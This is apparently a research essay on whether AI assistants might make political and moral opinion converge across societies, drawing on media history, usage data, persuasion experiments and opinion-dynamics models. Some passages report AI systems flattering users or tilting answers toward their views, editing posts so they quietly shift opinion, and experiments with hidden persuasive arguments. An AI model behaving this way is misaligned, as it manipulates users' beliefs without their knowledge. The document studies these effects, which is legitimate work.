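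Far fewer people use assistants for news, with 13 percent of adults doing so in the Pew survey. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use for news rose from 7 to 10 percent worldwide in a year, but only 1 percent of people called AI their main source of news. Press Gazette (2026) reported that much of the growth was in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that the share was not rising in Britain or the United States. If assistants favor Western values, their influence on news audiences may therefore be growing in some of the places where opinion is furthest from those values.

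People interested in news use assistants for it most. According to the Reuters Institute, 16 percent of people on the far left and 15 percent on the far right got news from a chatbot each week. Higher use at the extremes would help narrow differences of opinion if assistants gave these people more moderate answers and they accepted them, but people with strong political commitments are usually the hardest to persuade. Many users also use assistants to examine what they read elsewhere. The most common use was asking follow-up questions, and a third of users asked whether a source was reliable.

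### How often politics comes up

The largest count of political conversations is in Zu's *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used AI models to classify 4.3 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found politics in 3.9 percent of them. Zu defined politics broadly, to include asking how to claim a government benefit or drafting a complaint to a public agency as well as discussing an election. Most of the political conversations were practical. People asked for information, drafted text or worked through documents far more often than they expressed an opinion.

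These conversations are not a representative sample. Most come from a free service whose users agreed to let researchers publish their chats, and others come from a site for comparing models or from links that people shared. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, notes that the largest collection contains more casual and creative use than Anthropic's own service.

Usage figures for Claude are similar. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used data from April and May, with conversations sorted into narrower topics.

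| Conversations | What counts as political | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections, 2023–2025 (Zu) | Anything involving government or public power | 3.9% |
| Claude, April–May 2026 (Free Systems) | "Politics and public record" as the topic | About 0.5% |
| Claude, September 2026 (cited by Velez and colleagues) | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude, September 2026 (cited by Velez and colleagues) | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
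| Claude, September 2026 (cited by Velez and colleagues) | Requests for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |
| The experimental assistant, August–September 2026 (Velez and colleagues) | The midterm elections | 0.7% |

The estimates differ more than tenfold, mainly because they count different things. Participants in the hidden-argument group had about eight conversations a week. At the September rates for Claude, someone who used an assistant that often would discuss politics or social issues about twice a month and elections about twice a year. They would ask how to vote once every few decades. Real use is less regular. A few people probably account for much of the political conversation, and interest rises near elections. Free Systems estimates that holding a primary in May raised the political share of a state's conversations by about 20 percent.

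Only 3 percent of the political conversations with Claude in Free Systems' data ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. An explanation can still influence opinion through the facts it includes and leaves out. A small share of total use also does not necessarily mean little influence. Free Systems notes that Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6 percent of what users saw, but this did not convince everyone that the platform had little effect on politics.

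People who do ask for voting advice may not all get the same answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, from becoming mayor. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. A voter who wanted Pratt to win would presumably have received different advice. Such conversations could help people vote in line with their existing aims without making those aims more alike.

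Major events can also change how people talk about politics. Zu compared American conversations just before and after news organizations called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. The share about politics did not rise substantially, but users became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme. Similar conversations outside the United States did not change in this way. After an election, users may therefore tell an assistant more about what they already believe, which gives it more opportunities to agree with them.

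### Moral questions in personal advice

People may bring moral questions to assistants more often as personal problems than as political issues. Abortion came up in only 0.04 percent of conversations on the experimental assistant, and immigration in 0.3 percent. But someone who asks whether to lend money to an unreliable brother, or how honest to be with a dying parent, is also asking a moral question. Zu's political categories exclude most such conversations.

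One in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support, not far below the 13 percent who used them for news. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). These figures are only a rough guide to how often people ask chatbots moral questions, because a person may want comfort without asking what is right, and people also raise such questions when they ask about work, money or health.

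In a program that let outside researchers study Anthropic's usage data, a Stanford team found that more than half of the Claude conversations it analyzed involved tasks that affected other people or would be hard to undo. Such tasks were most common when people wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. This finding does not show how much moral advice Claude gives, because a task can have serious consequences without raising a moral question.

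Personal advice avoids both obstacles that limited the effect of the hidden arguments about UBI. The user raises the subject, so the argument reaches them, and they want an answer and may not have a firm view yet. The conversation can also last long enough for a detailed argument. In these respects it is closer to the experiments in which people discussed a moral dilemma with an assistant, where the effects were much larger. Assistants also resemble each other most in how they weigh values in everyday dilemmas, so their influence here would be more uniform than in party politics.

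There are two reasons for caution. An assistant gets only one side of a quarrel and may agree with the person describing it. And someone who accepts advice about a brother's loan may not change their general beliefs about what family members owe each other. People who received similar advice could act more alike in similar situations but still answer a survey about values differently.

We can't tell from the available counts whether personal advice contains more moral content than politics does, because none of them measures moral content across all conversations. The outside teams in Anthropic's program wrote their own questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation in samples of about 250,000. Researchers could use the same method to count how often people ask for a moral judgment and how often Claude gives one.

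## What the broadcast cases share, and how assistants differ from broadcasters

Nobody has counted how often assistants give moral advice, so for now the best guide to how years of exposure can affect opinion is the record of older media.

| What arrived | What moved | Roughly how much | How long it lasted | More alike or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network television, United States | Positions of House members | About 1 SD closer to the national average over 20 years | At least until the data end in 1967 | Politicians more alike; citizens not measured |
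| Fox News, United States | Republican vote share | Up 0.3 to 0.7 points in 2000 | At least 20 years | Unclear at first, probably less alike once the audience became partisan |
| Globo's soap operas, Brazil | Births | Down 5% a year | Unknown once every area had the signal | Social classes probably more alike, regions unclear |
| Cable television, rural India | Reasons women accepted for wife-beating | 0.16 fewer out of six (disputed) | Unknown; measured after about half a year | Villages closer to cities, women in them possibly less alike |
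| Berlusconi's channels, Italy | Vote for his party | Up about 1 point | Five elections | Early and late towns less alike |
| West German television, East Germany | Support for the East German regime | Up a quarter to a third of an SD | Unknown; the regime fell within a year of the survey | No closer to West Germany politically, closer on family size |
| Serbian radio, Croatia | Vote for extreme nationalists | Up 2.3 points | One election studied | Less alike |

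Every case showed an effect, but most were small. The shifts in votes ranged from a third of a percentage point to a little over two points. The two largest effects measured in standard deviations come from unusual groups, politicians and young people who had mostly grown up with West German television. The list probably also makes media look more influential than they are, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish.

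A new medium's effect depended on what it replaced. Television raised turnout in American counties with few radios and lowered it in counties with many. In Indian villages, where people had learned about the world mostly from their neighbors, it showed them city life. By the same logic, an assistant that replaces advice from a grandmother or a priest could make moral opinion more uniform, since their advice differs from place to place. An assistant that replaces a partisan news feed would be more likely to make its users moderate.

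Entertainment mattered as much as news. Globo, Indian cable and the early Mediaset channels did not argue for any party or policy, and most East Germans watched Western television for fun. So an assistant that avoids politics could still influence values through what it treats as normal when people ask about work, marriage or children.

Researchers did not directly measure a fall in the spread of citizens' opinions in any of the seven cases. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that broadcasts influence people than that they make people's opinions more alike.

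How far the broadcast cases apply to assistants depends on how assistants differ from broadcasters. A difference can change how much opinion finally moves, whether it moves toward other people's opinions or away from them, or only how soon it gets there.

### Reasons to expect a larger effect

Users can question an assistant, which viewers can't do with a newscaster. Simon reports that in the large British persuasion experiment, a conversation changed opinion 41 to 52 percent more than a single fixed message did. If a conversation moved people by 10 points, for example, a message would move them by about 7. In a study covering the United States, Canada and Poland, AI conversations also changed preferences between election candidates more than video advertisements did. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) suggests that privacy helps, because admitting a mistake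 to another person, especially in front of others, can feel like a loss of status, while admitting one to a chatbot does not.

Some of the advantage comes from the number of facts rather than the dialogue, and an article can also contain many facts. Dialogue probably makes the effect larger, perhaps by half, but only among people who have such a conversation.

Assistants can also reach people at the moment of decision. About half of ChatGPT use is asking questions rather than producing text or completing tasks, according to an internal OpenAI study that Matthews cites. A couple may watch a soap opera years before they decide whether to have a third child, and most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation fades within months. An assistant can give advice on the evening of the decision, before its effect fades. But people can follow advice without changing their beliefs, and they usually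 ask with an aim already in mind. Timing should therefore increase the effect on what people do more than on what they think.

Unlike broadcasters, assistants supply much of the wording that people send to each other. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) cites studies of academic writing, professional communication, creative work and visual art in which AI made people more productive but narrowed the range of what they produced. These studies provide little evidence about the writers' own opinions. But if readers mistake similar wording for general agreement and adjust their views, the effect on opinion will be larger than the effect measured in users alone, and it will take longer to appear.

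Language barriers confined most broadcasts to their home countries. Assistants work in dozens of languages, so the same outlook can reach countries that never shared a television channel. This increases their possible effect on how much opinion differs between societies, but they could widen the differences as well as narrow them. Croatian listeners, for example, understood Serbian radio well, but their views moved away from the ones it broadcast.

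The clearest difference in speed is that a company can update its assistant for every user within hours, while Fox News needed years of deals with cable companies to reach most American homes. Vox mentions a July 2025 update after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler." But opinion doesn't change as fast as the assistant, and users quickly notice a change that crude. Vox also argues that companies would struggle to build political bias into a model without making it worse at the work businesses pay for. An update therefore mainly affects how soon an influence begins. If an update shifts opinion equally in many countries at once, researchers might also mistake that shift for convergence.

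### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Assistants lack the captive audience that Prior described for network newscasts, because users choose the subject and seldom choose politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them.

Much of the cost of persuading voters comes from getting their attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the price of reaching people is included. AI can talk to voters almost for free, so the saving would be far larger if conversation were the main expense.

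Users choose what to discuss with an assistant, which greatly reduces the effect in party politics. It reduces the effect less in personal morality, where people bring up the subject themselves. Some AI answers also reach people who never asked for them. According to Matthews, users on X ask Grok to settle public arguments, and everyone following the argument can read the reply.

Suspicion of bias also limits how much assistants can persuade people. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's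 training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). The share of people who gave up the belief entirely dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, which counts against a possibility DiGiuseppe and Robison had considered, that people might stop paying attention. The warnings worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

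The true reduction may be somewhat larger. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, and the researchers had selected people who held the belief, so some of them would have agreed with it less the second time even without the conversation. If this effect accounts for 0.2 points of each drop in belief, the part due to persuasion fell from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34 percent.

Even so, people who saw a warning that directly attacked the assistant's neutrality still moved toward the economists, and most of the effect remained. Suppose two camps average 40 and 60 on an opinion scale, and both use an assistant whose position is 50. If each camp moves a tenth of the way, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. If one camp distrusts the assistant and moves 28 percent less, the gap shrinks to 18.3. Distrust of this kind slightly reduces the convergence but doesn't reverse it. It would matter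 more if it led one party's supporters to give up assistants or switch to a different one. The stronger warning did make people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, by 0.20 SD.

People who want a very different assistant may not find one. Vox describes a study of more than 1.6 million requests on X for Grok or its rival Perplexity to check a fact. The two agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. Matthews attributes such agreement to training on similar text. Existing rivals therefore probably reduce the effect only a little, at least on factual questions. Rivals could still reverse the effect if people chose assistants by party or country.

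### Assistants that adapt to the user

Fox News sent the same program to liberals and conservatives, and the audience did the sorting. An assistant can do the sorting itself by tilting its answers toward each user's views. Critics often conclude that assistants will drive people apart, but a small extension of Campante and Hojman's equation for American television shows that this doesn't follow from adaptation alone. Suppose that an assistant has a standard answer and moves a fraction m of the way from it toward the user's view. Then

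new view = old view − a × (1 − m) × (old view − standard answer)

where a is again the strength of the medium's influence. Take a user at 70, a standard answer of 50 and an a of 0.1. With no adaptation, the user moves to 68. If the assistant adapts halfway and answers at 60, the user moves to 69. If it adapts fully, the user stays at 70. Only an assistant that goes beyond the user's own position, say to 80, pushes the user outward, to 71.

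By this reasoning, an assistant that partly adapts to its users' views makes any convergence smaller, and only one that exaggerates those views makes opinions diverge. The equation doesn't account for the danger that an assistant that agrees exactly with its user can still supply new arguments for the user's side, which may make the person more confident and harder to persuade later. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, people who leaned opposite ways moved closer together even though the assistant favored each person's side. Differences between ChatGPT's answers to actual Democrats and Republicans were also small.

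How much future assistants adapt will depend on how companies earn money. Vox notes that models tend to align more with a user over long conversations, and that a company struggling to win business customers might compete by flattering people. Matthews suspects that serious cases affect a minority of users who have given the assistant a lot of context, and expects the threat of large payouts to discourage flattery. He isn't confident about either.

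### Private answers and common knowledge

People who watched a newscast knew that millions of others were watching it too. A person who asks an assistant about marriage or religion usually doesn't know what it told other people. This difference could matter a great deal for moral norms, because people often follow a norm only as long as they expect others to follow it.

In *Elevating Common Knowledge*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2015) explains why in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe gives the example of a million people who would each join a march, but only if the others came too. Each may privately support the cause, yet nobody marches because nobody expects the others to. Telling each person separately that the cause is good changes nothing. The organizers have to publicize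 the march so that everyone can see that everyone else has heard about it.

Public rituals do this, which is why Chwe's *Rational Ritual* discusses political ceremonies, the circular layout of festivals in the French Revolution, and advertising during the Super Bowl. People standing in a circle can see one another paying attention. A Super Bowl commercial reaches a huge audience, and each viewer knows that many others are watching.

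The end of footbinding in China shows how quickly a moral norm can collapse. Parents bound their daughters' feet because a girl with unbound feet would have had trouble finding a husband as long as other families kept the custom. Reformers founded societies whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The practice had lasted more than 1,000 years but collapsed within a generation, according to research by the political scientist Gerry Mackie that Chwe describes.

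Eric Arias tested the idea in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small town in Oaxaca, Mexico, with an audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The town loudspeaker played it once, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching part of the town. Some households in that part received the program on a CD and had no reason to think anyone else had heard it. Arias invited some households within range of the loudspeaker to listen together near the town hall.

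People who heard the CD at home did not significantly change their attitudes to violence against women. Those whose households were invited to the public session were about 20 percentage points more likely than the CD group to sign a petition for a support group. They also became more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, perhaps because they realized how common it was. The program was the same, so the difference suggests its public delivery mattered. But the study covered one town and one hour-long program, only about a quarter of the invited households attended, and the two parts of town may have differed in ways Arias couldn't measure.

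Public media can also strengthen a norm that reformers oppose. *The Media or the Message* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2022) reports a trial in Burkina Faso in which researchers gave radios to 800 women in areas with no family planning campaign. The women's use of contraception fell by 5.2 percentage points, mostly among those who wanted fewer children. The researchers suggest that radio increased the pressure to behave as most people in the area did. Where stations broadcast an intensive campaign, women who received radios used contraception more.

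A private assistant lacks this pull toward local custom. It may bring people's private opinions closer to its own answer without changing their public behavior, because each person still assumes that the neighbors disapprove. Privacy therefore weakens the effect on norms, at least at first, though it may help individuals change their minds without losing face. If private opinion shifts far enough and people then discover how many others agree with them, a norm could change suddenly, as footbinding did. This is speculation, since nobody has tested it with assistants.

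Conversations with assistants are also becoming less private. Everyone on X can read Grok's replies there, people share screenshots of answers, and a user who knows that an assistant gives nearly everyone the same answer can guess what others have heard. Users still can't be as sure of what others have heard as people in a crowd can.

### Expert opinion and moral questions

If assistants pull opinion toward a common point, the philosopher Dan Williams expects that point to be expert opinion. He made the argument in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, a March 2026 essay, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Williams argues that social media let ordinary people bypass editors and academics and spread popular views that elites had kept out of public debate. He thinks assistants reverse this because companies compete to sell expertise. As Roper relates the argument, partisan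 or false answers would make the product less useful and expose its maker to lawsuits and reputational damage. An assistant can also explain what experts think to one person at a time, without condescension, for as long as that person likes.

Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus* traces the idea to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who proposed about a century ago that official bureaus of experts should gather facts and explain them to the public.

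Some evidence supports the argument on factual questions. Vox cites studies in which talking to an AI made people less skeptical of the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccine safety. DiGiuseppe and Robison found the same for the consensus among economists, though their model had instructions to defend it. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, instead expects AI to reduce experts' market power. The paper opens with the example of Didier Raoult, a French scientist who answered critics of his COVID-19 claims by pointing to his credentials. The two predictions are compatible, because an assistant can spread a field's consensus while making users less willing to defer to any individual expert.

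Moral questions are harder, because they may have no expert consensus to spread. Grundmann, in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, argues that relying on scientists may work for technical problems with uncontested science, but that scientific facts do not imply what anyone should do. Doctors can say how reliably they predict that a patient has six months to live, but their training doesn't settle whether the patient may ask for help to die. An assistant that favors one answer to that question passes on the values in its training text or its maker's choices, even if it sounds as authoritative as it does about vaccines.

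In the network era, a consensus of respectable opinion could easily pass for neutrality on a moral question. In 1961, the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. Matthews notes that Smith could have said the same things without trouble a few years later. Hvylya reports that Williams acknowledges this kind of risk, conceding that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that assistants might reduce the diversity of ideas.

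Williams's argument is mainly about the direction in which assistants will move opinion, and it offers little evidence of how far. It gives a reason to expect views on factual questions to converge on what specialists believe. That could also narrow some moral disputes, such as those over capital punishment that depend partly on whether it deters murder. Where people agree on the facts but still disagree about what is right, expertise gives them no common view to converge on, and any common influence comes from the values that assistants happen to share.

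## How large the effect could be

A simple model can use the existing evidence to give a rough range for how far assistants could move opinion across a society. It needs estimates of how much an assistant changes its users' opinions, which positions it moves them toward, and how quickly the effect fades.

### One round of influence

Suppose each user moves a fraction p of the way toward the assistant's position, m:

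new view = old view + p × (m − old view)

This is Campante and Hojman's equation for television with different symbols. The two societies have averages of 40 and 60, each with an SD of 20. If p is 5 percent and everyone uses one assistant at 55, the first average rises by 5 percent of 15 points, to 40.75, and the second falls by 5 percent of 5 points, to 59.75. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 19. Differences between people in the same society also shrink by 5 percent, so each SD falls to 19.

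| Scenario (p = 5 percent) | Averages | Gap | SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 and 60 | 20 | 20 and 20 |
| One assistant at 55 | 40.75 and 59.75 | 19 | 19 and 19 |
| National assistants at 30 and 70 | 39.5 and 60.5 | 21 | 19 and 19 |
| One at 55, used by a random half of each society | 40.4 and 59.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 and 19.5 |
| One at 70, used by 20 percent of the first society and 80 percent of the second | 40.3 and 60.4 | 20.1 | 19.8 and 19.2 |
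| One at 55 that moves halfway toward each user's view | 40.4 and 59.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 and 19.5 |
| One at 55 that overstates each user's distance from it by half | 39.6 and 60.1 | 20.5 | 20.5 and 20.5 |

If two societies each use their own national assistant, opinion becomes more uniform within each society while the two move apart. Unequal adoption can also widen the gap, even when both societies use the same assistant and move in the same direction. This can happen when the average opinion in the society that uses the assistant more lies between the other society's average and the assistant's position. Acceptance of divorce or homosexuality could follow this pattern if people in the most permissive countries were also the heaviest users.

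The SDs in the table are less certain than the gaps because the equation assumes that someone twice as far from the assistant's position moves twice as far. In Velez and colleagues' open conversations, people further from the middle of the scale moved slightly less, if anything, and in Lyu and colleagues' experiment the SDs mostly rose. A smaller gap requires only that the more distant society move further toward the assistant, on average, than the nearer one.

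### What lasts

People also drift back. Friends, family, work and religion hold a person's opinion near some position of its own, h. If each month opinion moves a fraction p toward the assistant and a fraction r back toward h, it settles where the two pulls are equal:

p × (m − view) = r × (view − h)

Solving for the view gives

lasting shift = p / (p + r) × (m − h)

With p at 0.005, the lasting shift is about 5 percent of the distance to the assistant's position if r is 0.10 and 33 percent if r is 0.01. Someone who would otherwise stay at 40, and whose assistant is at 55, would settle at 40.7 in the first case and 45 in the second.

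The two cases would be hard to tell apart in an experiment lasting a few months. After a year, the person with the high r would have moved 3.5 percent of the distance and the person with the low r 5.5 percent. The first would by then be most of the way to a final position, while the second would keep moving for many years.

Halving r has the same effect in the formula as doubling p. Persistence still deserves more attention than the size of any single shift, because a conversation that changes someone's opinion a lot at first can have less lasting effect than a passing remark. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points, and 17 percent of what remains fades each month. After a year, about 1 point is left. A remark that moves the person 2 points, with 1 percent fading each month, leaves about 1.8 points. Most experiments with assistants measure only the shift on the day of the conversation.

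Some sociologists would expect most shifts in opinion to fade. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested whether people's survey answers change because they keep revising their views as they learn new things or because they temporarily depart from a fixed baseline. The fixed baseline fit the American survey data better for most questions. But *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence, from surveys that followed people for longer, that attitudes do change after major life events. An assistant that someone consults during a divorce or after the birth of a child might therefore shift their baseline.

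Age probably matters too. *The Effect of Age at Arrival* (2026) found that immigrants who came to Britain at a younger age ended up with views on gender roles closer to those of British-born people, and that age made the most difference for people from countries with norms very different from Britain's. Living in a country influences people far more than using an assistant does, but the finding suggests that a low r is more plausible for children who grow up with assistants than for adults who start using them at 50.

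### When other people move too

The position h may change if a person's friends also use assistants. The standard way to represent this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes it as a model in which people keep a fixed innate opinion but express a mixture of that opinion and what their neighbors express.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI that edits people's posts to a model of how they influence each other's opinions. The researchers first asked nine language models to polish human-written posts without changing the meaning. The edits still tended to shift the opinion expressed, for example in favor of feminism and against atheism. In the model of opinion change, the AI acts as an "invisible neighbor" connected to everyone, with a fixed position. If people give 30 percent of the weight to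 their innate opinion, and editing pulls each post 10 percent of the way toward the AI's position, the average opinion eventually shifts 1.9 times as far as editing first shifted the average post. In simulations on part of Twitter's network, the multiple reached 8.9.

The highest multiples come from populations with weak opinions of their own, and the simulations assume that adopters run every post through the AI. But the same reasoning applies to the simpler formula. Suppose half of the pull back is toward the society's current average opinion and half is toward a fixed position. With p at 0.005 and r at 0.10, the average then shifts by 9 percent of the distance instead of 5, because the society's average has moved and no longer pulls people all the way back. The spread within the society still falls by only 5 percent, so social influence strengthens convergence between societies more than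 convergence within them.

### Choosing values for p and r

The most direct estimate of p comes from Martin and Yurukoglu's model of American cable news, in which watching a channel for an hour a week moves a viewer about 5 percent of the way to the channel's position over a year, or 0.4 percent a month. Assistant users get much less political content, perhaps two conversations a month at the rates reported for Claude. If each conversation lasts ten minutes and influences people as much per minute as cable news does, p is about 0.0003, or 0.03 percent a month.

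A second way to estimate p is to multiply how often an issue comes up by how far one conversation moves people. On the assistant built by Velez and colleagues, immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations, or about once every ten months per person. Abortion came up about once every six years, and economic problems about once every seven weeks. The effect of an ordinary political conversation is harder to estimate. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision tasks, people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 SD closer together. The two halves of a bell-shaped distribution are about 1.6 SD apart on average, so this closed roughly 14 percent of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues, however, found no change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans. If we guess that each conversation closes 2 percent of the gap, p is 0.002 for an issue like immigration.

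The high value of 0.01 comes from the hidden arguments about basic income, which moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in eight weeks. If the position the assistant argued for was 2 points from the average user's view, people moved a little over 1 percent of the way toward it each month. Ordinary assistants are not instructed to argue for a position, so 0.01 is probably close to a ceiling for most political issues.

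For moral questions, almost everything is a guess, including how often people ask for advice. The effect of one conversation may be larger than in politics. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness when it was below. Strict ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and lenient ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. These shifts cover between 16 and 69 percent of the distance to the midpoint. An assistant without such instructions would presumably do less, perhaps 10 percent. If people raise the same kind of moral question once every four years, ten months or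 three months, p is about 0.002, 0.01 or 0.03.

Estimates of r vary even more widely:

- Feelings about the other party faded fastest. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), only about 21 percent of the effect of a five-minute conversation was left after a week.
- The large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues implies an r of about 0.6, since around 40 percent of the effect on political views remained after a month.
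- In the later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 15 percent remained after a median of ten months, which implies an r of 0.17 if the effect faded steadily.
- On moral judgments, the results of Lyu and colleagues imply an r between 0.3 and 0.7. Teng and colleagues found no fading at all after two weeks, but only 47 people returned. Their chatbot also always pushed toward the middle, which is where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, though the researchers report that this drift doesn't explain their result.
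- Broadcast effects lasted longest. West German television's influence on beliefs about effort and luck seems to have persisted for up to ten years after reunification, and an r of 0.01 means that half of an effect is gone after nearly six years. But people kept watching in most of the broadcast cases, so some of this persistence may be renewed influence.

No single rate fits the British figures. An r of 0.6 would leave almost nothing after ten months, yet 15 percent of the effect remained. Most of the effect of persuasion seems to vanish within weeks, while a small part stays. That small part matters more when people encounter an influence repeatedly. Suppose 85 percent of each shift fades at a rate of 0.6 a month and the other 15 percent at 0.01. The amounts of one shift remaining each month then add up to 0.85 / 0.6 + 0.15 / 0.01, or about 16 times the original shift. A steady r of 0.06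 gives about the same total. The ten-month follow-up is therefore compatible with an r of 0.17 or 0.06, depending on what happens afterward, and no experiment with assistants has followed people for longer.

| Input | Value per month | Evidence | What is a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, political, low | 0.0003 | Cable news, scaled down to 20 minutes a month | Length of conversations; equal effect per minute |
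| p, political, middle | 0.002 | How often immigration comes up | Effect of each conversation |
| p, political, high | 0.01 | Hidden arguments about basic income | Distance to the assistant's position |
| p, moral | 0.002, 0.01 or 0.03 | Moral experiments, loosely | Frequency and effect of conversations |
| r, high | 0.17 | Ten-month follow-up | Steady fading |
| r, middle | 0.06 | The same follow-up | How slowly the surviving part fades |
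| r, low | 0.01 | Broadcast effects that lasted for years | Whether assistants could have effects like these |

### What these values imply

The next table gives the formula's result for each combination. Each result is how far regular users would eventually move from their own position toward the assistant's, as a share of the distance between the two.

| | r = 0.17 | r = 0.06 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
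| p = 0.0003 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 3% |
| p = 0.002 | 1% | 3% | 17% |
| p = 0.01 | 6% | 14% | 50% |
| p = 0.03 | 15% | 33% | 75% |

The right-hand column probably doesn't apply to adults. With an r of 0.01, 90 percent of a shift in opinion should remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 15 percent did. The column is better read as a warning about people whose views are still forming.

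Leaving it out, the range for political questions is 0.2 to 14 percent, with a middle value of 3 percent. For moral questions it is 1 to 33 percent, with a middle value of 14 percent. If about half of each society uses assistants, as in the United States, the effect on the averages is half as large. In the middle case, a 20-point gap between two societies would then shrink to about 19.7 points on a political issue and 18.6 on a moral one. Social influence could perhaps double these reductions. Most of the change would take years, because it comes mainly from the part of each shift that fades slowly.

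These figures also assume that everyone's assistant has the same position and that people move toward it, which is more plausible in personal morality than in party politics. Even in personal morality, other forces could easily hide a 7 percent reduction in the distance between societies. In the World Values Survey, countries' views on euthanasia moved 61 percent further apart over four decades.

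### When models learn from their users

So far we have treated the assistant's position as fixed. In practice, companies train new models on users' reactions to answers and on recent text, some of which earlier models wrote or influenced. This feedback loop could strengthen convergence.

In a simple model of this feedback loop, retraining an assistant on its users' writing changes the style they converge on but not how different they remain in the end, provided they all conform to the same degree. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) reaches this result by comparing a fixed language model with one continually retrained on the text of writers who mix their preferred style with the model's. The same algebra works for opinions. Suppose people in the two societies move a third of the way toward the assistant's position. If the assistant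 stays fixed at 55, the averages settle at 45 and 58.3. If it learns equally from both societies, it ends up at 50 and the averages settle at 43.3 and 56.7, so the gap is 13.3 points in both cases. If three-quarters of the training text came from the second society, the assistant would settle at 55 again, so the society that writes more has more influence on where both averages settle.

Personalization preserves more variety in this model. If half of what each person's assistant learns comes from that person alone, the final gap is 16 points.

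Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that the loop is more dangerous, because people may mistake an echo of their own beliefs for independent evidence. In their model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines what everyone believes. People treat that estimate as new information, although it partly repeats what they told the AI themselves. They become more confident, the AI picks up their confidence and passes it on, and they count the same evidence again. The group locks in, becoming ever more certain of a wrong answer, if

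(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough.

Even a billion users would not make lock-in inevitable, because trust tends to fall as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues note. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 among its users, λ₁ is 1 / (N − 1), and the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, meaning people would have to trust the assistant more than themselves. The model also concerns questions with a right answer, which observation can eventually reveal. Observation may not correct moral opinions in this way, though people also have no reason to treat an assistant's moral view as a measurement.

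Qiu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The first is a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model each held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Over 200 rounds, they consulted an "authority" that could see and summarize all their opinions. On all four topics, their opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. But these simulated people had no friends, jobs or memories to pull them back, so their r in the formula above is zero, and even a tiny p eventually brings everyone to the same point.

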